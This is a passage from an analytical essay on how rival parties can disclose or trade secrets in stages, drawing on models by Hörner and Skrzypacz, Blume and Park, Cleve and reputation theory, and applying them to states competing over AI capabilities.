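Now suppose she sells two tests. An incompetent agent has a one-in-three chance of passing the first, so the overall chance of failure is one half and the firm pays 1/6. If she passes, the firm's belief rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Any incompetent agent who passed the first test fails the second, so the chance of failure is again one half and the firm pays another 1/6. A competent agent always collects both payments, for a total of 0.33. An incompetent agent always collects the first payment but collects the second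 only a third of the time, so she averages 0.22.

She could divide the proof further. A test that raises the firm's belief by a tiny amount dp sells for about γ·dp/p. Adding up these prices as the belief rises from p to 1 gives γ·ln(1/p), or about 0.46. The table shows what happens when every test has the same chance of failure.

| Number of tests | Competent agent earns | Incompetent agent earns on average | Firm expects to pay |
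|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The firm learns the same thing overall however many tests the proof is divided into, so it expects to pay the same total and has no reason to object to dividing it. This moves money from incompetent agents to competent ones, because an incompetent agent tends to drop out before the later payments.

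An agent whom the firm trusts less should give the first test away. Suppose p is only 0.10. A test that could raise the firm's belief to 0.20 would be worthless to the firm, which still wouldn't hire her. She could sell one complete test for 0.10, but she does better by first offering a free test that raises the firm's belief to 0.25 if she passes, and then selling the rest of the proof as before. A competent agent can then earn up to 0.46. The firm still expects to pay 0.10, because it sees a 40% chance that the agent will pass the free test and expects to pay 0.25 if she does.

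Hörner and Skrzypacz's published result has the same pattern. They show when the agent should give away part of the information at the start and sell the rest in "dribs and drabs". They also find that she can capture only part of the information's value, as in the example, where a competent agent is worth 1 to the firm and earns less than half of that.

A 2011 version of the paper examines how gradual selling affects the agent's willingness to acquire the information. In the example, a competent agent who sells a single test earns no more from it than an incompetent one, so the sale gives her no reason to become competent. She earns 0.11 more than an incompetent agent if she sells two tests, and 0.28 more if the tests are very fine. State A's choice between building a capability and bluffing could depend on a similar difference.

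The figures rely on generous assumptions about the tests. With ten tests, an incompetent agent passes the first one 83% of the time, and the scheme works only if she eventually fails one. If she had one trick that passed every test, like the bluffer in the break-in example, she would earn as much as a competent agent. If a competent agent had a 5% chance of failing each test and one failure ended the sale, she would have a 40% chance of losing the sale over ten tests.

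### Does selling in sequence raise more money?

Rivera Mora and Rodriguez (2025) prove in *Information Selling under Prior Disagreement* that if the buyer and the seller start with the same beliefs, the seller earns no more by selling information in sequence than all at once. This seems to contradict the argument so far.

The two papers are consistent because their sellers know different things. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's seller is as uncertain about the answer as her buyer, so she cares about her average revenue, which for Hörner and Skrzypacz's agent would be 0.25 however many tests there are. But that agent knows whether she is competent, and if she is, she cares only about what competent agents earn, which rises from 0.25 to 0.46 with more tests. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez point out that she would have no preference between a gradual sale and a single one before learning her type, and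 that in some equilibria of her model she sells everything in the first period. Hörner and Skrzypacz show that gradual selling can help a competent seller, but their model doesn't predict that every sale will be gradual.

Selling information in stages does raise expected revenue when the buyer and seller start with different beliefs. In Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's example, a manager has to decide whether to update a firewall. The right decision is worth 1 to him and the wrong one is worth nothing. He is 90% sure that his data are safe, so he would pay only 0.1 to find out for certain. The seller thinks the chances are even. She begins with a free test that always raises an alarm if the data are vulnerable and gives a false alarm one time in nine if they are safe. An alarm reduces the manager's confidence to 50%, and he will then pay 0.5 for a definite answer.

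The seller thinks there is a 5/9 chance of an alarm, so she expects to earn 5/18, or about 0.28, almost three times what she would get from a single sale. The manager thinks the chance of an alarm is only 20%, so he still expects to pay 0.1. Both are content with the arrangement because they disagree about how often he will have to pay.

In both papers, selling in sequence makes the buyer pay more after some early test results than after others. This benefits a seller who considers the results that raise the payment more likely than the buyer does. The competent agent does so because she knows that she will pass, whereas the firewall seller merely has a different opinion from the buyer.

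A seller can gain only so much from disagreement. When the two sides disagree about the relative likelihood of every pair of possible answers, each extra round raises her revenue, but by amounts that shrink towards zero. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez show that her revenue can't exceed the price of a single sale multiplied by the largest ratio of her probability to the buyer's for any possible answer. In the firewall example this ceiling is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which she can't reach even with unlimited rounds.

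The paper also concludes that regulators can protect the buyer by banning free samples. From the standpoint of someone whose beliefs lie between the buyer's and the seller's, the buyer pays more in a sequential sale and learns no more from it. A free demonstration could similarly lead state B to give up more than it expects if it raises B's demand for the next one. This would be most likely where A and B disagree about something neither knows for certain, such as how exposed B's power grid is.

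### What a third party adds

Hörner and Skrzypacz also find that a third party lets the agent extract the maximum surplus. In the example, a competent agent could earn at most 1. The firm expects to pay 0.25 and there is a 25% chance that she is competent, so she would receive 1 if incompetent agents were paid nothing. Without a third party, she earns less than half of this even with an unlimited number of tests, because incompetent agents keep some of the early payments.

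An examiner whom both sides trusted could reach the maximum in this example with one test. The examiner would take a payment of 1 from the firm, run the complete test, and give the money to the agent if she passed or back to the firm if she failed. Rivera Mora and Rodriguez's ceiling is also 1 for a seller who is certain of a claim that the buyer thinks is 25% likely (0.25 × 4 = 1).

The examiner might steal the idea. Anton and Yao suggest that a venture capitalist can judge an idea's value and has less incentive to steal it than a company that would use it directly. They also describe a model by Biais and Perotti in which an inventor needs favourable opinions from two experts. An expert who wanted to steal the idea would still need the other's opinion, but asking for it would reveal that the idea was promising, so the second expert could then steal it from the first.

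### How businesses do it without patents

Michael Burstein's *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (Texas Law Review, 2012) argues that businesses often solve Arrow's paradox without patents or copyright. Burstein uses examples from software and biotechnology to show inventors and entrepreneurs combining several methods to find capital and development partners. He says the usual account of the paradox wrongly treats information as a single asset that anyone can use once they have seen it.

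*Are intellectual property rights necessary for robust innovation?* (2012), a post on the patent-law blog Written Description, summarises Burstein's argument using concentric circles. The innermost circle contains the core of the idea, which the owner wants to keep secret. Around it is information about what the idea can do, and further out is information only loosely connected with it. The owner can disclose from the outside in, deciding how far to go as the talks progress. For A's grid model, the outer circle might contain the size of A's security team, the middle one the number of flaws the model finds in a day, and the core the training method.

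Owners can also choose what to show. An inventor might demonstrate a prototype but withhold the tacit knowledge needed to make it. This works less well when anyone who sees the product can tell how it works.

Businesses combine selective disclosure with agreements and customs. A contract can set out how the two sides will exchange information and settle disputes, even if it doesn't specify the information. Industry customs may require people to return favours or give credit for ideas, and a company that breaks them can lose its reputation.

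Some inventors go ahead with less protection than this. The Bend Bulletin's *Why startups are sharing ideas without legal protection* (2014) describes how Andy Moeck, seeking money for a mobile games company in 2011, asked a partner at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins to sign a nondisclosure agreement. The firm refused, and he made his pitch anyway. Such a pitch need not give much away because, as an article in the National Law Review explains, telling people what a business can do generally doesn't disclose how it does it.

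These examples show that staged disclosure is possible without patents, but not how often it goes wrong. Burstein calls for more empirical research and regards patents as one of several solutions, each suited to some circumstances. The advice about pitches also depends on the audience. An investor who learns that something is feasible may have no way to exploit that knowledge, but a rival state with its own laboratories would.

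### When the buyer is a rival state

State B would usually pay state A in concessions. It might withdraw troops, relax an export ban or accept a less favourable treaty. The firm in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model can make payments as small as it likes, and with ten equal tests the first costs it only about 0.04. Political concessions often come in larger pieces, so B may be able to make only two or three of them. A could still benefit from splitting its proof, because going from one test to two captures about two-fifths of the gain that unlimited tests would bring. (B may also have secrets of its own to offer in exchange.)

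Concessions can also be easier to reverse than payments. An agent keeps a payment whether or not she passes the test, but if B withdraws troops as a concession, it could send them back the next day. If A expects this, it will give the concession little weight and may be unwilling to run even the first test.

Reversible concessions could, however, help rival states, which have no court to enforce a bond as an inventor does. Without a bond, Anton and Yao's seller earns nothing. If B relaxed an export ban but said it would reimpose it if A's claim proved false, A would have something to lose by bluffing. This resembles the inventor who sells his patented part first and uses the proceeds as a bond. To get the initial concession, A would need an equivalent of the patented part, such as a demonstration that B could watch but not copy because it lacked the necessary chips.

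A bargain between states would also need some way to expose a bluff. The inventor forfeits his bond if the product fails in the market, where every product is eventually tested. A weapon or cyber capability may never face such a test if it succeeds as a deterrent. B might then keep honouring a bargain with a bluffer, or break one with an honest state that it had begun to suspect of bluffing.

The largest difference is that B is also A's competitor. Anton and Yao's inventor gives away a sample to sell the rest. In a version of their model with only one buyer, he loses nothing by giving away the sample, because that buyer will eventually learn everything. A wants to keep the rest of its secret permanently, so anything B learns from a demonstration is a loss to A.

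Leakage limits how finely A should divide its proof. In the hiring example, a competent agent's earnings rise from 0.25 with one test to 0.33 with two, 0.37 with three and 0.39 with four. If each test also leaked know-how worth 0.03 to A, the best number would be three. If each leaked 0.05, it would be two. A would gain from dividing its proof more finely only if the smaller tests also leaked less. So if every demonstration leaks some fixed amount, A should prove itself in a few substantial steps rather than the many small ones in Hörner and Skrzypacz's model.

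B might also respond to the proof in a way that no buyer in these models does. A firm that learns an agent is competent hires her, and they share the gains. B could give way, but it could also start a crash programme or attack early, like Fearon's declining state, and A would have to judge whether to trust B not to do either. Gill's model of a race includes part of this danger, because the follower may use what the leader discloses to catch up. The leader in that model benefits from disclosure mainly when its lead is moderate. If the same held for states, A would have most reason to show its work when it was somewhat ahead.

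Anton and Yao's model also depends heavily on competition between buyers, since the two firms bid up the price of the inventor's remaining know-how. But A usually has one particular rival to convince. It could threaten to give the capability to a third state unless B made concessions, as the inventor in the 1994 model threatens to tell a second firm. That inventor doesn't plan to use the idea himself, though, so he loses nothing if both firms have it. A would be arming a state that might later use the capability against it, so B would have good reason to doubt the threat.

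## Taking turns: exchange when both rivals hold secrets

If State B has secrets that A wants, it can trade them for A's secrets instead of making concessions. What A reveals in one round may then get it something in return in the next. Blume and Park (2022) show in *Quid pro quo* that such a trade can work even when both sides know from the start that one of them will lose by it. In their model, each side believes what the other reveals, but there is a danger that the other side will use the shared information first.

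### Two journalists and a chemical spill

In Blume and Park's example, two journalists from competing publishers want to identify the factory behind a chemical spill. One knows when the spill happened and the other knows which chemicals the factories use, so each has a different list of suspects. They know that the culprit is the only factory on both lists. In each period, a journalist can reveal names from their list, publish an accusation, or do nothing.

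The first journalist to publish the right name gets a positive payoff, α, and the other gets a negative payoff, β. If neither publishes, both get zero. A false accusation would be so damaging that neither will guess. Each period of delay multiplies a payoff by δ, which is just below 1 if the journalists are patient.

Suppose each list has two names, and Journalist 2 reveals one of hers. That name has an even chance of also being on Journalist 1's list. If it is, he knows it is the culprit and publishes. If it isn't, he still has two suspects and does nothing. She can then infer that the factory she named was innocent, so she publishes the other one. Each of them wins half the time. Blume and Park call her reason for disclosing the "screening motive", because she learns from whether he acts.

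Now suppose Journalist 1 has three names and Journalist 2 has two. He reveals one of his, and she has a one-in-three chance of recognising it and winning. If she doesn't recognise it, she reveals one of hers, for the same reason as before. He wins if he recognises it, and otherwise she wins. Overall, he wins a third of the time. He takes the first risk because he expects a name in return, which Blume and Park call the "quid pro quo motive".

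Reciprocity alone could not support this exchange. Each journalist has a limited number of names, so whoever makes the last disclosure gets no name in return. A journalist who cared only about getting names back would refuse to make it. The previous disclosure would then become the last, so the other journalist would refuse to make that one, and so on back to the start. Screening solves this problem. The last journalist to disclose reveals every name but one and finds out whether the remaining name is the culprit by seeing whether the rival publishes.

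### When losing costs too much

With three names against two, Journalist 1's expected payoff from going first is

(δβ + δ²α + δ³β)/3.

When δ is near 1, this is close to (α + 2β)/3, so he gains only if α + 2β is greater than 0. Blume and Park assume this condition holds, so a one-in-three chance of winning makes an exchange worthwhile. If α is 3 and β is −1, he expects to gain 1/3. If β is −2, he expects to lose 1/3 and keeps his list to himself. The table shows how quickly the incentive disappears as losing gets worse.

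| Payoff from losing (β), with α = 3 | Chance of winning needed to break even | Going first, two names each | Going first with three names against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | +1 | +1/3 |
| −2 | 40% | +1/2 | −1/3 |
| −3 | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| −6 | 67% | −3/2 | −3 |

At β = −2, Journalist 2 would still be willing to reveal one of her two names to a rival with three, since she wins half the time when she goes first. Whether the exchange happens then depends on the better-informed journalist. If both had three names, neither would start the exchange.

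Once the loss from coming second is as large as the gain from winning, no exchange can leave both sides expecting to gain. Their chances of winning add up to one, so their expected payoffs can't add up to more than zero. This makes it hard to trade secrets that lead to a decisive capability. If the first state to build some AI system could disarm the other, each might gain a good deal by winning but would lose its independence by coming second. An exchange is more plausible for a secret such as a cheaper training method, where the loser would be at a disadvantage for a year or two.

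The condition can be too strict because it compares an exchange with a world in which nobody ever finds the answer, when a rival laboratory might well find it without help. If A thought B was likely to find it first anyway, and put its own expected payoff from refusing at −1, an exchange worth −1/3 to A would be better than refusing. B would have less reason to agree if it also expected to win without an exchange.

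### Small steps and many rounds

A journalist who reveals too much at once will probably lose before getting anything back. Blume and Park's argument implies that neither journalist will reveal more than a share α/(α − β) of the names still on the list, because even certain victory afterwards wouldn't make up for the risk. With α = 3 and β = −1, the limit is three-quarters, so a journalist who started with a thousand names and revealed the maximum each time would still have about four left after four disclosures.

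The limit matters less than how the rival responds. Suppose Journalist 1 has eleven names and Journalist 2 has five. In the basic version of Blume and Park's strategy, Journalist 1 would have to reveal seven names at once, leaving him with fewer secret names than she has, before she replied. He would win only about 22% of the time, which is less than the 25% he needs. In a more gradual version they also describe, he reveals three names, she reveals two, he reveals four, and she reveals two more. He then wins about 44% of the time. He reveals the same seven names in both versions, but in the gradual one he gets two of hers before revealing his last four.

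When the lists are of equal length, one journalist starts by revealing a single name, and then they take turns revealing two at a time. Two journalists with ten names each may need nine disclosures to find the culprit, and two with a hundred each may need ninety-nine. A longer list means a journalist knows less, and Blume and Park prove that the number of rounds needed to be sure of finding the truth grows without limit as the lists get longer.

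The steps also get riskier. With ten names each, the first disclosure has a 10% chance of revealing the answer, while the last, which discloses two names out of three, has a 67% chance. An exchange could therefore go smoothly for a long time and then break down near the end, where most of the risk is.

The journalists lose little by using many rounds as long as each round is quick. If they are patient enough, they do almost as well as if they had pooled their lists immediately. But rival states might need months to arrange each session and check what they had received, and the secrets could lose their value before an exchange with dozens of rounds was finished.

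### Honest disclosures and visible reactions

The journalists can withhold names but can't invent them. Blume and Park show that this matters by considering what would happen if they could lie. When each has three names, Journalist 1 could begin by naming a factory that isn't on his list. It can't be the culprit, so he runs no immediate risk, and his rival would reply with two real names. Honest talk is sustainable only for the last disclosure, where screening gives the speaker a reason to tell the truth, so a longer exchange needs hard evidence.

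That requirement is hard to meet when two AI laboratories trade ideas about how to train a model. A could pass off a failed method as promising, and B might need months and a great deal of computing power to find out. A demonstration would be harder to fake but might reveal little about the method behind it.

The exchange would also unravel if the journalists could disclose only factories they had already ruled out. If Journalist 1 gave his rival such a name and she did nothing, he would learn nothing about his remaining suspects, so screening would no longer reward the last disclosure. Two laboratories that agreed to share only their failed experiments might have the same problem.

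Screening also depends on seeing whether the rival acts. A journalist who has identified the culprit publishes immediately, because a scoop is worth nothing until it is public. A state that had worked out how to build a weapon from A's latest hint might build it in secret. A would see nothing happen and might conclude that the hint had been useless. A would then have received no secret in return, and could not reliably infer anything from its rival's inaction. I think this is the biggest obstacle to applying the model to rival states.

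The journalists also have to be confident that their combined lists identify the culprit. Blume and Park find that if this is in doubt and a false accusation would be ruinous, no exchange ever exposes the factory. Even if the journalists promised to reciprocate, they couldn't swap everything at once unless they also promised not to publish until both had disclosed. Rival states have nobody to enforce an equivalent promise.

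### Other reasons to keep talking

Exchanging information can be difficult even without rivalry. *Strategic Information Exchange* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2018) studies two players who lose nothing when the other learns the truth. In its example, each player has a coin that lands on its likelier side two-thirds of the time. Each repeatedly guesses how his own coin landed, but has seen only the other player's. They can't talk, so a player can share what he knows only through his guesses, which sometimes means making a guess he expects to be wrong.

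Each player can expect to be right two-thirds of the time by always guessing the more likely side. If the game has a fixed last round, they can't improve on this, because nobody will accept the loss from a bad guess without expecting information in return. If the game has no fixed end and the players are patient, both can do almost as well as if they knew the answer from the start. They exchange most of the information early and use later disclosures to compensate each other for earlier losses. The journalists don't need an endless game, because screening rewards whoever discloses last.

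Blume and Park contrast their journalists with the competitors in a 2008 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, who build on each other's ideas. A firm that hears an idea may think of an improvement, which it could not have done otherwise, and pass the improvement back. Each firm therefore has a reason to be honest, since a false idea would end the conversation. The exchange continues if

pb ≥ θ,

where p is the chance that the other firm will improve on an idea, b is the value of each new idea as a fraction of the one before, and θ is the share of customers the two firms compete for. If p is 0.5 and b is 0.95, they keep talking as long as they compete for less than about 47% of their customers. Two states that compete over almost everything would need to be nearly certain of getting a useful idea back.

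Stein's model also suggests that a leader has less reason to start a conversation with a newcomer than to continue one with an equal. The leader would give away all the ideas it had accumulated and could expect only one new idea in return. With the same values of p and b and a 10% overlap in customers, a firm with seven ideas wouldn't start a conversation with a newcomer.

Some parties would gain from cooperating but don't know whether they are suited to each other. Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed (2018), in *To reveal or not to reveal*, give the example of two firms that are considering a merger but want to keep their information private if the deal falls through. The best procedure for everyone is to reveal traits one at a time, in an order that depends on how sensitive each trait is. A trait's rarity doesn't affect the order, because revealing a rare trait gives away more at once but also causes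 more unsuitable partners to drop out before they learn anything else.

This could suit two states that would sign a treaty only if both had a certain capability. They could compare less sensitive facts first and stop at the first mismatch. The journalists are worse off, because one of them is certain to lose if the exchange succeeds.

### Releasing a secret one bit at a time

Cryptographers have studied a similar problem in which two parties want to swap secrets and neither will go first. *How to Exchange (Secret) Keys* (Blum, 1983) is an early paper on it. In one approach, called gradual release, each party hands over an encrypted copy of its secret, and the two then take turns revealing their keys one bit (a 0 or a 1) at a time. If one party quits, the other can try every possible value for the bits it hasn't received.

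Each missing bit doubles the number of keys to try. A party that quits when it is one bit ahead therefore has half as much searching to do as the other, which is a small advantage if their computers are equally fast. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* describes what happens when one party's computer is faster.

That work (2021) gives the example of an investment firm whose supercomputer is a thousand times faster than a small investor's personal computer. The firm can quit as soon as it has enough of the key to work out the rest on its own, while the investor would need much longer to do the same.

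Suppose the investor's computer can try a million keys a second and the firm's can try a billion. The table shows the longest each search could take.

| Bits still missing | Firm's search | Investor's search |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37 years | 37,000 years |
| 50 | 13 days | 36 years |
| 40 | 18 minutes | 13 days |
| 30 | 1 second | 18 minutes |

If the firm quits with 50 bits missing, it has the investor's secret within two weeks, while the investor may need decades to get the firm's. A computer that is a thousand times faster can work out about ten more missing bits in the same time. The firm could make the exchange fairer by revealing ten bits before the investor revealed any, but only if both knew how fast the firm's computer was.

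### Cleve's limit

Even when both sides have equally powerful computers, some unfairness remains. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for a simpler task, in which two people who don't trust each other flip a coin by exchanging messages. Either may quit at any point, and the other must still settle on heads or tails. Cleve asked how far a cheat could shift the odds from fifty-fifty.

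At every stage, each person has a backup answer to use if the other hangs up. Before they exchange any messages, the two backup answers are independent, so if each is a fair coin flip they match only half the time, but by the end they must match. So agreement must develop during the exchange, and at some point one person's backup answer will reflect the result better than the other's. A cheat can look at his own backup answer and decide whether to hang up now or after one more message, depending on which result he wants.

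Cleve listed 4r + 1 ways of cheating like this in a protocol with r rounds and averaged their effects. If the two people always agree when both are honest, the average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of these ways must produce at least that much bias. This minimum falls from 1.2 percentage points over 10 rounds to 0.12 over 100, but no finite number of rounds removes it.

The best protocols known at the time had a much larger bias than Cleve's minimum. Their bias shrank only with the square root of the number of rounds, r, so halving it took four times as many rounds. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, by Moran, Naor and Segev, later reduced the bias to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum. The protocol secretly picks a decisive round. Before that round, each party receives meaningless random bits, and from then on both receive the real result. To bias the result, a cheat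 would have to quit in exactly the decisive round, but can't tell which one it is.

Cleve's result concerns coin flipping rather than trading secrets, and he thought a small remaining bias was acceptable for many purposes, including exchanging secrets. But Moran and colleagues explain that his result rules out complete fairness in general when two parties compute something together without a trusted third party, though some tasks are exceptions. *Network Oblivious Transfer via Noisy Channels* (2025) still lists it among the basic limits on such computations. *Why Quantum Bit Commitment And Ideal Quantum Coin Tossing Are Impossible* explains simply why fairness takes time. If both parties will stop as soon as one is ahead by a hundredth of a bit, they need at least a hundred rounds to learn a one-bit answer.

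The last-disclosure problem appears in cryptography too. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* notes that the known protocols for swapping secrets all had a fixed upper limit on their running time, which makes them unsuitable for selfish parties. A party that wants to learn as much as possible while the other learns as little as possible has no reason to send the final message. A and B would therefore do better with a treaty that leaves the number of exchanges open than with one that schedules exactly ten. They could also hide which session contains the most valuable material, as Moran and colleagues' protocol does.

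### A rival that needs fewer hints

Like the firm and the investor, states differ in how well they can use a partial secret. A laboratory with more researchers and chips can test more guesses about what is missing, and it may already have pieces of the answer.

Suppose A and B each have a capability that takes ten ideas to copy, and they swap one idea per round. A could work out the last two by itself, while B could work out the last five. After five rounds, B has all it needs and can stop, but A still needs three more ideas. Making the steps smaller wouldn't help, because B could still stop halfway.

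B could even things out by giving A three ideas before the swaps began. After five rounds, A would have eight ideas and B would have five, and both could finish alone. But this works only if A has judged B's ability correctly, and B would rather look less able than it is to avoid giving the extra ideas. If A overestimated B, and B could work out only the last two ideas, A could stop swapping after five rounds and finish alone, while B would still be three ideas short.

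The journalists adjust similarly. A name from a list of eleven is less likely to be the culprit than a name from a list of five, so the journalist with the longer list reveals more names to run a comparable risk. Blume and Park show that an exchange can still work despite some uncertainty about the length of a rival's list. In their example, Journalist 2 is unsure only whether her rival has two names or three, whereas A might be unsure whether B was six months or three years from a capability.

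The same uncertainty applies when A discloses something without asking for anything in return. As in the jigsaw example, a rival that already holds most of the pieces might need only one hint, though that hint would also save it less time. The worst mistake would be to assume that B is far behind and needs many hints when it has the researchers and computing power to turn two of them into a capability that would otherwise have taken it years to build.

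## Whether reputation can replace enforceable protection

Unlike an inventor whose idea is stolen, state A can't sue state B, but either state might behave well to protect its reputation. A's reputation for honesty is B's belief, based on past claims B could check, that A's next claim is true. B's reputation for restraint is A's belief, based on B's past conduct, that B won't exploit what A shows it. A's honesty helps with the problem of doubt, but even a perfect record wouldn't stop a rival from taking A's method after seeing it. A rival's reputation for restraint helps with that second problem, expropriation.

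### What honesty saves the discloser

Suppose again that B starts out 20% sure that A has a model that finds flaws in power-grid software, and that A would certainly announce such a model if it had one. If B thinks A would make the same announcement without a model, B learns nothing from the announcement. But if B thinks A would lie only one time in ten when it had no model, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises B's belief to 71%. Two successful break-ins would have had the same effect, but the announcement achieves it before A has shown B anything.

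The table shows how many break-ins A then needs to make B at least 90% sure, and how much those break-ins leak in the jigsaw pattern, where the pieces of a secret are worth more together than separately.

| Chance that A would lie if it had no model | B's belief after the announcement | Tests still needed | Jigsaw leakage from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 20% | 4 | 100% |
| 1 in 3 | 43% | 3 | 56% |
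| 1 in 10 | 71% | 2 | 25% |
| 1 in 30 | 88% | 1 | 6% |
| 1 in 40 | 91% | 0 | 0% |

A good reputation is therefore most valuable when the last tests leak the most. But it doesn't protect what A reveals in the remaining tests, and it can't prevent the feasibility leak.

### Honesty when lying would pay

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined how people decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser may be a friend who shares the listener's interests or an enemy who doesn't. Because the listener can judge only by what the adviser does, even an enemy has a reason to give accurate advice for a while. The enemy lies once the stakes are high enough to justify losing all future influence. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how actors manage and exploit intelligence sources, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in such models.

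A clean record can therefore be weak evidence of honesty. Suppose B is 80% sure that A is honest, and A makes a minor claim that turns out to be true. If a dishonest state would also have told the truth, B should remain 80% sure. If a dishonest state would have lied half the time, B's confidence should rise to 89%. B learns about A's honesty only from occasions when a dishonest state might have lied. Accurate reports about A's older models may be poor evidence of what A would say about a model that could decide the contest.

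*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a seller that can erase bad entries from its record at a small cost. In the model, a longer good record makes customers more confident that the seller is honest. But a dishonest seller becomes less likely to supply good quality as its record grows, because each new good entry improves its reputation by less. It also becomes more eager to erase a bad entry, since it has more reputation to lose. A state could similarly publicise its successful tests and classify its failures.

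States may have reasons to be honest even if they aren't especially virtuous. In 2002 the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that when a state is caught bluffing, others are less likely to believe it in later disputes. A state may therefore concede a minor issue rather than bluff, to preserve its credibility for issues it cares about more.

In *Honest Threats*, Guisinger and Smith (2002) present a related model in which others believe a country or leader only while its record is clean. If the record belongs to the country, a bluff also harms later governments. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, since a successor would have a clean record, and this gives the leader a personal reason to be honest. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy is more effective when leaders are accountable at home. An AI laboratory's record of candour might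 similarly belong to the company or to its chief executive.

The basic incentive in these theories fits a simple condition. Let g be what A would gain from one lie, and v the value to A of being believed in each later period. Let δ be the weight A gives to a payoff one period away, relative to the same payoff now. If B would never believe A again after a lie, A should stay honest as long as

g ≤ δv/(1−δ).

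The right-hand side adds up the value of being believed in every future period, which is δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on. With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the sum is 9, so A stays honest as long as a lie gains it no more than 9. The limit is much lower if the contest might end soon, because A may never face the consequences of lying. A 20% chance of ending each period reduces the effective δ to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the limit to about 2.6.

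| Chance each period that the contest ends | Limit if B discovers every lie | Limit if B discovers half of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The right-hand column matters because a bluff that deters an attack may never be tested. The limit also falls if B eventually forgives A. If every lie is discovered and the relationship has a 20% chance of ending each period, the limit is about 2.6 when B stops believing A permanently and 2.1 when B does so for only five periods.

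A's reputation for honesty would be least reliable when A is close to a decisive AI capability. A would have more to gain from lying than ever before, and might not expect to need B's trust for much longer. For ordinary claims, such as how many flaws last year's model found, A has less to gain from lying and more future credibility to lose.

The condition also assumes that B believes A to begin with. A state with a bad record may fail to persuade others even when it tells the truth, as Iraq found with its weapons declarations before the 2003 war.

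An honest state also has to be careful about what it announces. *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) models a patient player that faces a series of opponents and announces what it intends to do before each one responds. An honest player always keeps its word, while an opportunist may not. The patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty if its opponents are slightly unsure which actions are open to it. Without that uncertainty, it may do badly. Opportunists may make certain announcements more often than honest players do, so those announcements can arouse suspicion. A might have this problem with its most impressive claims, since a bluffer would gain the most from making them.

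### The last period

A known end date creates another problem, which the economist Reinhard Selten illustrated in 1978 with the example of a chain store. The chain has a monopoly and faces a series of potential competitors, one per period. If one enters the market, the chain can fight or give way. Fighting is costly, so the chain would do it only to discourage later competitors. In the last period there are none, so the chain gives way, and the last competitor enters. Fighting in the second-to-last period would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. A reputation for honesty could fail in the same way if A would lie in the last period.

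Selten thought it implausible that competitors would keep entering after watching several fights. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) and a separate paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that year explained why they might stop. If competitors think there is even a small chance that the monopolist is a "tough" type that always fights, an ordinary monopolist has a reason to fight early on, so that they keep thinking it might be tough.

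For example, suppose competitors gain as much from entering unopposed as they lose in a fight, so they stay out if a fight is more likely than not. Suppose also that deterring the next competitor is worth more to the monopolist than a fight costs. In the last period, the monopolist can deter entry only if it seems at least 50% likely to be tough. One period earlier, 25% is enough, because an ordinary monopolist will sometimes fight too. The threshold halves with each earlier period, and is below 1% with seven periods left. So in a 20-period game, a monopolist with only a 1% chance of being tough deters the first 14 competitors.

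B might trust A for most of a long rivalry even if B saw only a small chance that A would be honest when lying would benefit it. An opportunistic A would tell the truth to preserve that belief until the rivalry was so close to ending that A would gain more from lying than from keeping B's trust.

*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a source of information that the monopolist doesn't control. After each period, everyone sees a noisy signal of whether the monopolist is tough or ordinary. These signals gradually expose an ordinary monopolist even if it always fights, which makes fighting less worthwhile.

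In one example, a fight costs the monopolist 5, a period without entry earns it v = 1, and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Without signals, the monopolist can deter entry in the early periods of a long enough game if a fight costs less than δv/(1−δ), which is 19 here. With the signals, a cost of 5 is too high, and a monopolist with a low enough initial reputation can't deter even the first competitor, however long the game is.

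The signals don't have to be very accurate to have this effect. In the example, someone guessing from one signal whether the monopolist was tough would be right only about 63% of the time. Dilmé and Kolb's formulas bound how costly fighting can be before full deterrence fails. The table applies them to an extremely patient monopolist that earns 1 in each period without entry.

| Accuracy of a guess from one signal | Highest fighting cost compatible with full deterrence |
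|---|---|
| 57% | Between 11.5 and 16.6 |
| 63% | Between 2.1 and 4.9 |
| 75% | Less than 1.4 |

Without signals, this limit would grow indefinitely as the monopolist became more patient.

Intelligence gathering could give B similar signals about A. An intercepted message might show that A's leaders were willing to lie about their capabilities whenever it helped them. If B was likely to learn this anyway, A would have less reason to build a record of honesty. But intelligence can also encourage honesty by exposing particular lies. Bluffing about a data centre would be riskier for A if B might obtain a satellite image showing that it was empty. Dilmé and Kolb's model includes only signals about what type of player the monopolist is, so their result doesn't show which effect would be stronger between states.

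Their monopolist also sees the same signals as its competitors, whereas A usually won't know what B's spies have learned. A would have to infer B's beliefs from B's behaviour, a harder problem that Dilmé and Kolb are studying separately. The fixed end date also matters, because in a version of the model without one, full deterrence is possible whatever the signals, as long as fighting costs less than δv/(1−δ). This gives A and B another reason to leave the number of disclosures open.

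Rival intelligence agencies may find trust particularly hard to sustain. *Le Bureau des Légendes* models a double agent whom two agencies have each coerced. The agent survives only while both agencies' beliefs make them willing to continue. In the model, these arrangements are always temporary because the agencies learn more over time, the end of the game approaches and the risks accumulate.

### When everyone is tempted

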